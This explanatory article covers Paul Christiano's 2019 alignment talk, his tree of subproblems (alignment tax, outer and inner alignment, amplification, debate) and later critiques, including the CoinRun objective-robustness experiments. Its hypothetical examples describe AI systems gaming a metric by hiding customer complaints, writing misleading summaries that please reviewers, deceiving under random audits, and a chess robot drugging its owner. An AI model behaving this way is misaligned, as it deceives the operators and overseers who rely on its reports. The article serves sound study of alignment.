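# Paul Christiano's "Current work in AI alignment" talk and its tree of alignment problems

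## The 2019 talk and its first division of the problem

"Current work in AI alignment" is a talk that Paul Christiano, then a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, gave in San Francisco in 2019 at EA Global, the conference series of effective altruism. Members of that movement use evidence and argument to look for the ways of doing the most good, and many of them worry about the risks of advanced AI. AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what people want of them. Christiano wanted to show how the parts of the field fit together and where his own research sat among them. The talk follows one main slide, a tree with the goal "make AI go well" at the top. Christiano split that goal into subproblems and then split some of those again. Each box and everything beneath it form one branch.

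Christiano came to the subject from theoretical computer science. He received a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, then did alignment research at OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team (Filan, 2021, on the podcast AXRP). At about the time of the talk, he worked on OpenAI's safety team, was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and sat on the board of the research non-profit Ought (Bergal, 2019, *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*). When Bergal interviewed him for a project on AI optimism, he was relatively hopeful. Unlike researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he thought nobody yet had good evidence for confident pessimism. He has since become executive director of the Alignment Research Center and an adviser to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to *Paul Christiano*,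 a profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers.

On 13 October 2019, Christiano posted the slide on the forum LessWrong, with links to the video and the full set of slides, in *AI alignment landscape* (paulfchristiano, 2019). Highlighting marks the boxes where Christiano spent most time. Christiano also complains mildly in the post that people are often unclear about some of these distinctions. On 20 November, Shah (2019), in *[AN #74]: Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts*, opened that week's Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research, with the slide. The transcript, Christiano's *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), is dated 3 April 2020, and later that month the newsletter went through the whole talk layer by layer. The date of the talk itself is less certain. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* gives 29 August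 2019, which may be the day the video went online.

### Competence, alignment and impacts

Christiano first divides the problem into three branches: making AI competent, making it aligned, and coping with its impacts. Competence is how well a system achieves what it is trying to do. According to the Alignment Newsletter, this branch includes understanding humans well and most work on reliability and robustness (keeping a system working when conditions change), which other researchers might well classify as safety. The third branch covers problems that remain when AI systems work as their operators want, including those that can arise among many people and many AI systems at once. Many of these problems are for governments and institutions to address.

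A hypothetical example shows how the three branches differ. An electricity company uses an AI system to balance its grid. During a cold week, the system underestimates demand, and part of a city loses power. The system was trying to keep the lights on but forecast badly, so this is a failure of competence. Suppose instead that the system forecasts well but has come to pursue a low count of reported outages, so it diverts customers' complaints to a mailbox nobody reads. This is a failure of alignment, and better forecasting would not fix it. In a third case, the system runs the grid just as the company wants, and four hundred control-room staff lose their jobs. This problem belongs to the third branch because the system has no fault for engineers to repair.

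Companies and universities already put most of their AI research into competence because it sells. Making systems more competent also does not by itself make the world safer, because it enables them to do a great deal of harm, which weak systems cannot do whatever their aims. Christiano worked on the middle branch.

### Trying and succeeding

Christiano had defined alignment narrowly in an April 2018 essay. An AI system A is aligned with its operator H, the person or group it should serve, when A is trying to do what H wants it to do. This property is called intent alignment because other people use "alignment" more broadly. Christiano had earlier used the term "control problem", following Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Control differs slightly from alignment, since locking a hostile system in a very secure box would control it without making it aligned.

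Christiano explained the definition by analogy with a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what H wants. That assistant is aligned with H but may still misunderstand an instruction, know too little about the world to foresee a side effect, or foresee the side effect without knowing that H would mind it. An aligned AI system might even make a mistake as serious as building an unaligned system while trying to build another aligned one. Teaching the assistant more about H would improve the assistant's work but not make the assistant more aligned, because alignment in this sense concerns motive rather than knowledge or skill.

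If an assistant buys apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges, Christiano still counts the assistant as aligned. It was trying to get what H wanted and was only wrong about what that was. Philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading, because the assistant aims at "what H wants" under that description. On the *de re* reading, the assistant would have to aim at the specific thing H wants, oranges, so buying apples would count as misaligned. Christiano thought this second reading was defensible but less useful.

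Trying to do what H wants includes trying to find out what H wants. An aligned system has to decide whether to ask if H prefers apples or oranges before it sets off. It should consider how much the choice matters to H, how confident it already is, and how annoying H would find the question. It can misjudge this too, and fail to ask when it should.

There are several reasons to divide the problem here. Christiano expected the excluded problems to need quite different techniques, and thought many of them much less urgent. In the talk he described trying as perhaps the least anyone could want from an AI. A well-meaning system is also easier to correct. If an operator tells it about the oranges, it will probably buy oranges next time. The same information would not make a capable system with some other aim any more aligned, and the system might use it to pursue that aim more smoothly.

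However, this division puts some problems under competence that could turn out to be just as pressing, such as helping people understand their own values or protecting those values from manipulation by other AI systems. Someone who has the narrow definition in mind and hears that alignment is the urgent problem may conclude that these can wait. Christiano conceded in discussion that a definition is a bad way to rank research, and regretted the remark about urgency. But Christiano kept the category, because people who disagree about which problem matters most need to be able to discuss the problems one at a time. That seems a better defence than urgency, since it holds even if the competence problems prove to be worse.

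Christiano also called the definition "extremely imprecise", and the trouble starts with "trying". The word suits people well enough, but nobody has a settled way to establish what a machine-learning system is trying to do. A tempting shortcut is to say that the system is trying to achieve whatever objective its training optimised. Christiano thought this a mistake, and pointed to human beings: evolution optimised them for reproductive fitness, yet reproductive fitness is not what people set out to maximise. (This gap between the objective of training and the aim of its product comes back lower in the tree, as inner alignment.)

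Christiano found "what H wants" even more problematic. Discovering that H prefers oranges is a task for a competent system, but defining what it means for H to want something, precisely enough to guide a machine, is part of the alignment problem itself. Christiano held that nobody could build an aligned system without more clarity on this question. Under this definition, a program too simple to recognise H or communicate with H may be neither aligned nor unaligned in any useful sense. Christiano expected that there was a more precise concept behind the loose one, but thought researchers might have to make significant progress before they could tell.

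### The alignment tax

Even a developer who wants an aligned system may find that it costs more than an unaligned one. This extra cost is the alignment tax, which Christiano called "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" in the talk, as quoted by Wiktionary. The next level of the tree concerns what to do about it. The tax arises when an AI that robustly tries to do what its operator wants is less competent or intelligent than one the operator could otherwise have had. Besides money, LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* counts developers' time, extra computation and lower performance.

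Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. The term is another matter: Wiktionary has found no use of it earlier than the 2019 talk, and the essay *pop culture alignment research and taxes* likewise has Yudkowsky originating the idea and Christiano popularising the name. A version of the thought was in print two years before the talk. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, argued that aligning an advanced AI takes extra code and extra testing and means that a project cannot do everything the fastest way. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with the full range of human mental abilities.)

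Yudkowsky put this as a proposition that readers could vote on. It compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources, one that takes every shortcut and one that hurries where it can but stays careful enough to have a better than 25% chance of success. The proposition is that, in the ordinary case, the careful project needs at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. So if the reckless project takes two years, the careful one takes at least three. If the reckless one takes six, the careful one takes at least eight, because two years is less than 50% of six. Yudkowsky counted only time, whereas Christiano's notion includes any kind of burden, but time matters most in a race. According to the essay on pop culture, a developer deciding in advance sees the faster rival, and the chance that the precautions will prove unnecessary, much more vividly than the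 accident they would prevent.

At one extreme, the alignment tax is zero. An aligned system then performs as well as an unaligned one with the same resources, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. At the other extreme, alignment takes away all of the system's performance, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and none. According to LessWrong, the truth probably lies somewhere in between. Nobody can confidently say where beforehand, because developers learn how large the tax would have been only after they discover their mistakes.

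Christiano distinguished between paying the tax and reducing it. Paying it means getting decision-makers to care enough about alignment to accept the tax, and making it possible for them to pay it together. The Alignment Newsletter cites the OpenAI Charter as an example of how to do the latter. In that 2018 statement, the company committed, among other things, to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. Technical research aims to reduce the tax. Researchers can advance alignable algorithms, meaning ways of building AI for which an aligned version is known or looks achievable, or they can make the algorithms that developers already use alignable.

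Invented figures can illustrate each response. An unaligned system costs $100 million to build, and an aligned system of equal performance costs $130 million, a tax of 30%. Developers will accept a tax of at most 10%, for a total of $110 million, so they build the unaligned system, and the gap to close is $20 million.

Persuasion closes the gap by raising the extra cost developers will accept. For example, an accident might cost the company $300 million, and its managers might put the chance of one at 1 in 30 if they build the unaligned system. Their expected loss is then $10 million, so they will pay only 10% extra for the aligned one. If they become convinced that the chance is 1 in 10, the expected loss rises to $30 million and the aligned system is worth its price. Coordination can help even when managers are already convinced. Two rivals may each think the aligned system is worth $130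 million but refuse to pay more than $110 million because they fear the other will save the money and get ahead. If they make an agreement and each can check that the other is keeping it, both can pay the full 30% extra. The weakness of the approach is that it has to reach everyone who matters, since a single developer who will pay only 10% extra can still deploy an unaligned system.

Reducing the tax means bringing the extra cost of an aligned system down to the 10% that developers will pay. Suppose first that the $130 million system runs on a different kind of algorithm from its unaligned competitor. In the talk, Christiano contrasted systems that reason with models people understand, and hold beliefs people can read, with black boxes that developers optimise from outside. He thought that MIRI and a fair number of academics considered the first kind easier to align. Someone who agrees can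 reduce the tax by improving that kind. In the example, its cost must fall by about 15%, to $110 million. But ordinary research improves the black boxes too. If it meanwhile brings the cost of the unaligned system down to $90 million, developers will pay no more than $99 million for an aligned one, and at $110 million the tax is still 22%. This is why the EA Forum entry on the tax refers to "differentially" advancing alignable algorithms, which means improving them faster than their competitors.

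The remaining option is to alter the black box itself. Suppose researchers find a modification that makes the existing algorithm alignable and adds 8% to its cost. The aligned system now costs $108 million, and developers will build it. When the underlying algorithm gets cheaper and the unaligned system falls to $90 million, the aligned one falls to about $97 million and stays within the limit. The newsletter highlights the advantage of transforming a whole class of algorithms, such as deep reinforcement learning (which trains neural networks by trial and error), because every later improvement to the class would carry over to the aligned version. Christiano chose this line of work. The arithmetic assumes that the added cost stays at 8% and that the modification still produces an aligned system as the algorithm grows more powerful. Whether such a modification exists depends on what it takes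 to align a system that learns.

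## How the tree breaks down the alignment of learning systems

Under the branch on the alignment tax, Christiano lists three kinds of algorithm that someone might try to align: planning, deduction and learning. One intelligent system could contain all three. A planning algorithm predicts the result of each possible action and picks the action whose result scores best. A deductive algorithm derives conclusions from premises. A learning algorithm adjusts a system, usually a neural network, until its outputs score well on examples.

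Planning can go wrong because the score does not match what the operator wants, or because the algorithm relies on a mistaken decision theory (a rule for comparing actions). Newcomb's problem is the usual example. A predictor who is right 99% of the time offers a player an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor foresaw that the player would take it alone, and is empty otherwise. A planner that treats its choice as evidence about the prediction expects $990,000 from taking the closed box alone and $11,000 from taking both, so it takes only the closed box. A planner that counts only what its choice causes takes both, because its choice cannot change what is in the closed box and the open box adds $1,000 either way. Philosophers still disagree about which choice is right, and a programmer can build in one answer without noticing.

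Christiano said little about deduction. He asked whether some version of it avoids alignment failures, and suggested that its failures might be more subtle. This puzzled at least one reader, because the axioms and rules of inference in a formal system determine which theorems follow. If someone dislikes a validly derived theorem, the problem can only be the axioms or rules they chose. The reader suspected that Christiano had meant induction, since he had argued elsewhere that an idealised form of inductive reasoning could be dangerous.

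Rohin Shah, who founded the Alignment Newsletter, was fairly confident that Christiano did mean deduction. Shah accepted the point about axioms but replied that choosing the wrong ones is still a problem. The standard argument for worrying about AI is similar: if a perfect reward-maximiser behaves badly, the problem is the reward people chose. In both cases, people have failed to translate what they want into terms the machine acts on. Shah thought a program that only proves theorems is probably safe, but only because it does little that matters. Shah's answer explains why deduction has a box, but it makes the failure look much like a planner's bad score and doesn't explain the subtlety. Shah had also wondered, in a comment on paulfchristiano's post of the slide, whether the upper levels of the tree would suit powerful deductive systems as well as they suit learning.

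Christiano concentrated on learning, probably because that was how people were building AI. In a 2018 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he recalled that thinking in detail about the techniques in use had convinced him alignment was difficult. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, the transcript of Bergal's interview, he also cared more than MIRI about keeping aligned systems competitive with unaligned ones, which was a reason to work on the kind of system already leading the field. His favoured method, amplification, also relies largely on learning, though he thought it might work in other cases.

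### Outer and inner alignment

Christiano divides the alignment of learning systems in two. Outer alignment means finding a training objective that rewards the behaviour people actually want. Inner alignment, as the talk uses the term, means making sure that the trained system robustly pursues that objective, including in situations unlike its training. (Later writers gave "inner alignment" a narrower meaning and called Christiano's wider problem objective robustness.)

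To see where these problems sit in the tree, suppose a company uses an AI system to summarise supply contracts for managers, who read the summaries and sign the contracts. Developers trained the system by having reviewers score its summaries out of ten and adjusting it to earn higher scores.

One contract lets the buyer cancel with 90 days' notice unless production has begun. The system misreads the exception and reports that the buyer can always cancel. If it was trying to inform the managers, the mistake is a failure of competence.

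Now suppose the reviewers are busy and score the summaries without opening the contracts. They give nine to a short summary that describes the liability terms as standard, and six to one that warns of unlimited liability in three awkward paragraphs. The system learns to write what reviewers like, so it pursues its objective perfectly, but managers sign contracts they would have refused if they had known the terms. This is a failure of outer alignment, and more training on the same scores would make it worse.

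The developers respond by paying lawyers to read every contract in full and score the summaries for accuracy. The objective is now good, but nearly all the training contracts list the important duties under a heading near the front, so a system that only reports that section scores almost as well as one that searches the whole contract. Then the company starts buying from a foreign supplier, whose contracts put the duties in an annex. The system summarises the front section and leaves out the annex. This is a failure of inner alignment, because the system learned a shortcut that fitted the objective in training but not on unfamiliar contracts.

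To a manager, the missing annex looks much like the misread cancellation clause. One way to tell them apart is to ask the system about the annex directly. If it explains the duties correctly, it could understand them all along but was not looking for them. Often the answer will be less clear, so competence and inner alignment are harder to separate in a real system than in the tree.

The system could also do exactly what the company wants and still cause harm. For example, it might show the company that its contracts allow payment after 120 days. If the company then started paying every supplier that late, several small suppliers could go bankrupt. This problem belongs to the branch on coping with the impacts of AI.

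Christiano listed three possible tools for inner alignment: adversarial training, transparency and verification. In adversarial training, people or other programs search for inputs that make the system fail, and developers then train it on those inputs. This removes only the failures that the search finds. Testers might, for example, write contracts that hide important duties in annexes, footnotes and definitions. Transparency means looking inside the network to see what its outputs depend on. A researcher might discover that the summaries depend on the position of a heading and hardly at all on what the clauses require, without needing a contract that exposes the fault. Verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a requirement for every input of a given kind. The requirement is hard to state. A developer might prove that changing the typeface never changes the summary,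 but nobody has a formula for "leaves out nothing important".

Researchers had mostly studied these tools as ways to make AI systems reliable in general, which Christiano counts as competence. In the same comment, Shah explained why they also appear under alignment. A system with the right motives would hopefully check with people before doing anything unusual and irreversible, so occasional lapses in competence would matter less. But this only helps if its motives stay right in new situations, and ensuring that may require the same techniques.

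### Learning from a teacher

Outer alignment divides again according to whether anyone understands the task well enough to teach it, either by showing the system what to do or by judging its attempts. Christiano thought of the case where such a teacher exists as roughly the easy half of the problem, and the slide gives three approaches to it.

The system can imitate the teacher. For example, lawyers write 5,000 contract summaries, and developers train the system to produce what a lawyer would have written. The system can also learn from feedback. It writes two summaries of a contract, a lawyer picks the better one, and training makes summaries like that one more likely. Or the system can infer what the teacher prefers and then pursue that. It infers from the contracts managers sign or send back, and from the changes they make, that they fear unlimited liability more than late delivery, and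 it writes its summaries to reflect that.

Feedback and inferred preferences tend to require less data from the teacher than imitation, which is useful when the teacher's time is expensive. Inferring preferences requires an assumption about how behaviour reflects them, for example that people act more or less in their own interests. Feedback rewards whatever the teacher approves of, whether or not it is good.

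Christiano's own plans nevertheless relied on approval. The system would learn how highly a person would rate each action, without having to learn all of that person's values. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, argues that human values are subtle, but that a very crude model of people is enough to predict that they would disapprove of an attempt to kill or manipulate them. This argument is convincing for blatant harm but less reassuring for a polite but misleading summary, because the rater may approve of it.

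### Going beyond the teacher

In the harder half of outer alignment, no person can demonstrate the right behaviour or recognise it. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano imagined an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics nobody can follow. People can either approve the design and see what happens, or reject it and permanently give up a large range of things their AI could do. A later essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, uses "outer alignment" to mean just this half, the problem of overseeing systems smarter than the overseer when the overseer cannot get the right answers to check against.

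Christiano listed three approaches here too. One is to train a system on cases the teacher understands and hope that it extrapolates. Developers might train the contract summariser on twenty-page contracts, then use it on 3,000 pages of merger documents. At the time of the talk, this looked like the least promising approach because machine-learning systems had a poor record in situations very different from their training.

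Another approach is to infer robust preferences, meaning what the teacher really wants rather than what they state or act on. If that worked, a system could pursue those preferences in ways the teacher would never have thought of. But people make mistakes, and behaviour alone does not show which actions were mistakes. A manager who signs a contract that renews automatically may not mind the renewal or may not have noticed it, and the signature is the same either way. More generally, someone who perfectly maximises a set of values behaves exactly like someone who perfectly minimises the opposite set. To choose between such explanations, the system needs a theory of human error. If developers write that theory themselves, they can get it wrong just as they can get an objective wrong.

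The remaining approach is to build a better teacher. If some combination of people and AI can judge what a person alone cannot, developers can use that combination as the teacher and go back to imitation, feedback or inferred preferences. Christiano worked on this approach, mainly through amplification.

### Amplification

Amplification starts with a person who knows more than the AI and can train it in the ordinary way. As the AI improves, the person uses several copies of it as assistants, and the whole team trains the next version. For the merger documents, it might work like this:

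1. Developers train a first system, A₀, to answer small questions about contracts as a lawyer would.
2. The lawyer takes on a question too big for one person, such as whether the merger would leave the company responsible for another firm's pension debts. The lawyer splits it into smaller questions and gives each one to a copy of A₀.
3. The lawyer combines the copies' answers into an answer to the whole question.
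4. After doing this for many questions, developers train a new system, A₁, to give the team's answers directly. Researchers call this step distillation.
5. The lawyer starts again with copies of A₁ as assistants.

Suppose the lawyer always splits a question into three parts and each new system perfectly reproduces the team that trained it. A₁ then does the work of four people, one who splits the question and three who answer the parts. A₂ does the work of 1 + 3 × 4 = 13 people. After n rounds, the system does the work of (3ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/2 people, which is 364 after five rounds and 88,573 after ten, although the lawyer never consults more than three copies at once. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that by the end of training, the person has a minimal role and copies of the AI do most of the overseeing.

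This growth depends on hard questions breaking into pieces that each participant can handle. Some questions may not, because answering them requires someone to keep the whole problem in mind. In an early experiment, researchers tested amplification on simple algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The resulting system matched one trained on the correct answers, with only slightly more training. But the researchers had programmed how to split each question, so the experiment did not test whether people can split up messy ones.

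Amplification also has to keep the system aligned from round to round, and a group of aligned agents can still produce misaligned behaviour. In an example from the *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, one group of agents wants to increase YouTube's revenue and proposes increasing the number of views. Another group pursues that subgoal without knowing its purpose, and counts every view three times. Agents also make mistakes, which Christiano hoped to reduce by combining several answers. If one copy is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time and a majority of eleven nearly 99%. These figures assume that the copies err independently, but copies of the same system are likely to make the same mistakes. Christiano also wanted to reduce the number of inputs, such as strangely compelling arguments, that could make a whole team behave unpredictably. His agenda left open how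 to increase the abilities of aligned agents without introducing misaligned behaviour.

One safeguard is to make each new system stronger than the one before it but much weaker than the team that trains it, so that the team can examine its reasoning. Thorough checks take a lot of work, so the team would make them at random and punish deception severely. If a deceptive answer gains one extra point when nobody checks it, and the team audits one answer in a hundred, deception lowers the expected score only if the penalty is more than 99 points. Even then, every audit has to catch the deception, and the trained system has to respond to the threat of a penalty as its developers intended. The second condition is a matter of inner alignment, so this method for outer alignment already relies on some success with inner alignment.

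Small distortions could still build up as one assistant delegates to another a hundred times over. Christiano therefore wanted systems that were extremely cautious about whether they were really helping, and that checked with their overseer when unsure. He called this property corrigibility. He expected that it would be fairly simple to teach and that it would reinforce itself, since a cautious system would try to learn where it is not yet cautious enough. If that proved wrong, he would be much more pessimistic about the whole agenda.

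### Debate

Debate, which Christiano had proposed with Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei, is another way to build a better teacher. Two AI systems, or two copies of one, argue for different answers in front of a human judge. The judge picks the winner, which training then rewards.

Suppose the question is whether the company can leave the merger without paying. One debater answers yes and quotes clause 14, which allows either side to withdraw. The other answers no and points to schedule 6, which charges a fee to anyone who withdraws under clause 14. The judge only has to read two passages out of 3,000 pages, and probably would not have found schedule 6 without help.

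Debate works only if two assumptions hold. First, judging a debate must be easier than taking part in one, so that people can assess arguments they could not have thought of. Second, it must be harder to convince the judge of a lie than to refute it, or training will reward whichever debater lies better. The second assumption could fail if a debater can raise twenty false objections in the time it takes to answer one, or if the true answer rests on a long chain of reasoning that the judge cannot follow while the false answer sounds like common sense.

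In amplification, a person has to think of the right smaller questions, whereas in debate the AI systems learn to find the weak points. This could help when there are too many possible questions for a person to choose well. If an argument has ten supporting claims, each of those has ten more, and so on for six levels, there are a million claims at the bottom. A debate follows one path down to the claim where the debaters most disagree. The judge can safely ignore the rest only if the honest debater can find that claim.

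### Which boxes have to succeed together

The slide draws every division of a box the same way, but some divisions list parts that all have to succeed, while others list alternatives. The table gives one possible reading of each division and, according to the Alignment Newsletter, the box where Christiano worked. These boxes make up the highlighted path on the slide.

| Goal | Boxes below it | How they combine | Christiano's focus |
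|---|---|---|---|
| Make AI go well | Competence, alignment, coping with impacts | All have to go well enough | Alignment |
| Deal with the alignment tax | Pay it, reduce it | Alternatives that can share the work | Reduce it |
| Reduce the tax | Advance alignable algorithms, make existing ones alignable | Alternatives | Make existing ones alignable |
| Align an algorithm | Planning, deduction, learning | Every kind that the system contains | Learning |
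| Align learning | Outer alignment, inner alignment | Both have to succeed | Outer alignment |
| Outer alignment | Learn from a teacher, go beyond the teacher | Depends on whether a person can judge the task | Go beyond the teacher |
| Learn from a teacher | Imitation, feedback, inferred preferences | Alternatives | None |
| Go beyond the teacher | Extrapolate, infer robust preferences, build a better teacher | Alternatives | Build a better teacher |
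| Build a better teacher | Amplification, debate | Alternatives | Amplification |

How hopeful to be about the tree as a whole depends on which branches must all succeed and which are alternatives. Outer and inner alignment are both needed, so if each had an independent 70% chance of success, the chance of getting both would be 49%. If three alternatives each had an independent 40% chance, the chance that at least one works would be 78%. But the three alternatives here are not independent, because imitation, feedback and inferred preferences all rely on a teacher who understands the task. All three can therefore fail on a task that nobody understands.

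Christiano had written about inner alignment but worked mainly on outer alignment. If amplification failed, researchers could still try debate and other approaches to outer alignment. Solving outer alignment would not have been enough, because a summariser trained on a flawless objective could still leave out the annex.

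## How others reused, criticised and redrew the tree

The slide soon became teaching material. In April 2020, Shah opened issue 95 of the Alignment Newsletter, *A framework for thinking about how to make AI go well*, with a summary of the talk. The EA Forum's entry on the alignment tax takes its two approaches, paying the tax and reducing it, from the transcript. The person who proposed that entry thought the transcript was the usual place to send people, but wanted something shorter and less conversational. Jack Koch and Neel Nanda each wrote a guide to the field while getting into it themselves, and both recommended the talk. All these examples come from the forums around effective altruism and AI safety, the community Christiano was addressing. They show that the tree was a common starting point there, but not that universities or AI companies planned their research around it.

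Shah was also an early, friendly critic of the tree. In a comment on the slide Christiano posted, Shah noted that the tree attaches a tax to alignment but not to competence or to coping with impacts. Shah thought the tax on coping with impacts was left out for lack of space, since that will also take extra work, though perhaps not technical work. Leaving out a tax on competence fits Christiano's view that companies will pay for competence anyway. That is plausible when the buyer suffers from a system's mistakes, but if other people suffer, as when a delivery company's drones fall on passers-by, the company may skimp on reliability as it might on alignment.

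Policy appears twice in the tree because it can help developers pay the tax and help society cope with impacts. Shah pointed out that better coordination often does both, and gave the example of the worry over publishing GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. That worry led researchers to develop ways to detect machine-written text, which Shah counted as helping with the tax. It also led them to coordinate on when not to release a model, which Shah counted as coping with impacts. Swapping the two would be at least as natural, since a detector helps people live with models that are already public. Even this example is hard to place, which suggests that the two boxes overlap a good deal. Shah also doubted whether the upper levels suit AI that doesn't learn, but this has mattered less because the leading systems still rely on learning.

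### Koch's revised tree

Koch redrew the tree in *Mapping the Conceptual Territory in AI Existential Safety and Alignment* (2020) to include ideas from other researchers, and called the result only marginally different from the original. The new tree adds a box for research that clarifies concepts, puts alignment inside a larger branch called delegation, and replaces inner alignment with objective robustness.

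The new box holds what MIRI calls deconfusion, meaning work that lets people think about a subject without constantly lapsing into nonsense. MIRI compared the field to people trying to land on the Moon before they understand Newtonian mechanics. Koch's examples include research on what it means for a system to have a goal and MIRI's work on "embedded agency". Shah explained in *What's been happening in AI alignment?* that the standard theory treats an agent as separate from its environment, whereas a real agent is part of the world it acts on.

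This seems an improvement, because Christiano was unhappy with the vagueness of "trying" and "what H wants", but his tree had no box for making them more precise. Koch also set out several rival meanings of alignment that David Krueger had distinguished. For example, a system is "holistically" aligned with a person if it shares their ultimate values, and "parochially" aligned if it aims to do a particular task the way the person would like. Koch thought intent alignment was the more useful target, since it seems much easier to check that a system is trying to help someone than that it shares all of that person's values.

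### Many people and many systems

The delegation branch comes from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), which describes people as delegating tasks to AI systems. One person or a group may delegate to one system or several. Alignment in Christiano's sense is the simplest case, with one person and one system. The meaning of "alignment" becomes unclear in the other cases. If a company runs five systems, "aligned" could mean that each of them serves the company or that the five together do. If five companies share one system and want different things from it, it is hard to say what alignment would be.

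Critch and Krueger regarded alignment as the "first and simplest prerequisite" for living safely with advanced AI, but not enough to prevent disaster. In the interview that Koch discusses in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), Critch compared the remaining danger to pollution. People drive to work because they get the whole benefit of the journey but share the harm from the fumes with everyone else.

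The same thing can happen with perfectly aligned AI. Suppose ten companies fish the same waters, and each has an AI adviser that does exactly what its company wants. An extra boat earns its owner $100,000 a year but depletes the stock, which costs all ten companies, including the owner, $20,000 each. The owner still gains $80,000, so every adviser recommends buying a boat. Once all ten companies have bought one, each earns an extra $100,000 but loses $200,000. Critch thought human extinction was more likely to come from effects of this kind than from a failure to align individual systems.

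Critch also expected little time to prepare, because once one person can safely delegate to one powerful system, other people will want a share in it or will build their own. He argued that alignment research brings this moment closer, since a company can't sell a powerful system until it does what customers want. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to solve alignment eventually, but it is much less clear that they have one to solve problems whose harms are spread across everyone. Critch saw this as a reason to start on those problems before anyone had solved alignment.

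In reply to an essay by Critch, Christiano agreed that many important problems would remain in a world with aligned AI. But he seemed to doubt that researchers had to tackle them separately beforehand, since people with aligned systems might already have reasonable default ways to handle them.

Shah gave a fuller reply, which Koch added to the post on 30 December 2020. Shah accepted that aligning one system with one person does not guarantee a good outcome, but preferred to work on that problem because it is technical and unusually well-defined. Researchers can study whether a trained system is trying to hurt its operator without predicting what governments will do or how public attitudes will change. A solution would also help in the wider case, because people who want several parties treated fairly would benefit from an AI that aims at fairness as people understand it. Shah thought that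 governments, courts, police and competition law were better suited than technical research to the remaining problems, and supported people who worked on those approaches.

The dispute is over how urgently these problems need technical work and whether existing institutions can manage them. There is little disagreement about their place in the tree, since they already fall under coping with impacts. Shah guessed that Critch would object most to relying on institutions, but was not sure why. One possible reason is that courts and regulators often act only after harm has occurred. The argument about fairness also has a gap, because in the fishing example, an adviser that understands fairness perfectly will help only if the companies want it to be fair. A catch limit would solve the problem without new AI research, which supports Shah's view that this is mainly work for institutions.

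### Objective robustness and inner alignment

Koch's remaining change follows *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), in which Hubinger wanted to reserve "inner alignment" for systems that have learned to search for good actions by themselves. Shah explained the idea with noughts and crosses. Someone might search through many programs for one that plays the game well. The best programs found early on follow rules of thumb, such as starting in the centre. Eventually the search finds a program that itself searches through the possible moves and picks the best. Training a neural network is also a search, so it might produce a network that searches.

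Researchers call such a network a mesa-optimiser, and the standard by which it ranks its options its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective has to work well in training, but it can go wrong elsewhere. A player that has learned to look for three in a row might keep doing so in Connect Four, where it needs four. Hubinger calls a mesa-optimiser inner aligned if perfect pursuit of its mesa-objective would be acceptable when judged by the objective it was trained on.

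Not every system contains a search like this, but any system might pursue the wrong thing in a new situation. Hubinger's broader term, objective robustness, therefore refers to a system's behavioural objective, meaning the goal it appears to pursue. Capability robustness means that the system still pursues that goal well in unfamiliar conditions. The terms fit together as follows:

- In a mesa-optimiser, inner alignment gives objective robustness.
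- Outer alignment and objective robustness together give intent alignment.
- Intent alignment and capability robustness together give "impact alignment", which means that the system takes no actions people would judge to be bad or dangerous.

These implications hold in only one direction. For example, a system without an internal search can have objective robustness even though inner alignment does not apply to it. The table shows where the same failures fit in each scheme.

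| Failure | Box in the 2019 tree | Hubinger's term |
|---|---|---|
| The training objective rewards the wrong behaviour | Outer alignment | Outer alignment |
| In new situations, a system without an internal search competently pursues the wrong goal | Inner alignment | Objective robustness |
| In new situations, a system's internal search competently pursues the wrong goal | Inner alignment | Inner alignment, as part of objective robustness |
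| In new situations, a system pursues the right goal badly | Competence | Capability robustness |

Hubinger also defined intent alignment more strictly than Christiano had, by asking whether people would find perfect pursuit of the system's apparent goal acceptable. One commenter imagined a robot that wants to beat its owner at chess. A weak robot only looks for good moves, while a stronger one works out how to drug the owner's tea. By Hubinger's test, the weak robot is already misaligned, because perfect pursuit of its goal would involve drugging the tea.

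Some readers doubted that the pieces were as separate as the definitions imply. Shah expected systems to improve smoothly with more data, computation and capacity, without a clear divide between robust capabilities and robust objectives, and so preferred not to separate the two so sharply. Another commenter raised the case of a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous system. By Hubinger's third implication, this researcher must lack either intent alignment or capability robustness, but the researcher's intentions are good and it is hard to say which capability has failed. Christiano's looser category of competence covers the case easily because it includes not knowing enough.

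### The CoinRun experiments

Koch, Langosco and colleagues tested whether the failure described by the redrawn box happens, and in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) they gave what they believed were its first explicit demonstrations. Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. The researchers trained the agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random but reachable place.

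The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Its capabilities carried over to the new levels without its objective. The reward was for the coin throughout, so this was not a failure of outer alignment.

In training, going for the coin and going to the end earned the same reward, so the agent had no way to learn which one mattered. Koch and colleagues accepted that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to guess correctly, but they argued that this is what makes the problem hard, because complex environments contain many things that coincide with the reward in training and may not later. In another experiment, they trained an agent to open chests with keys in mazes that had twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, even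 though half the keys were useless.

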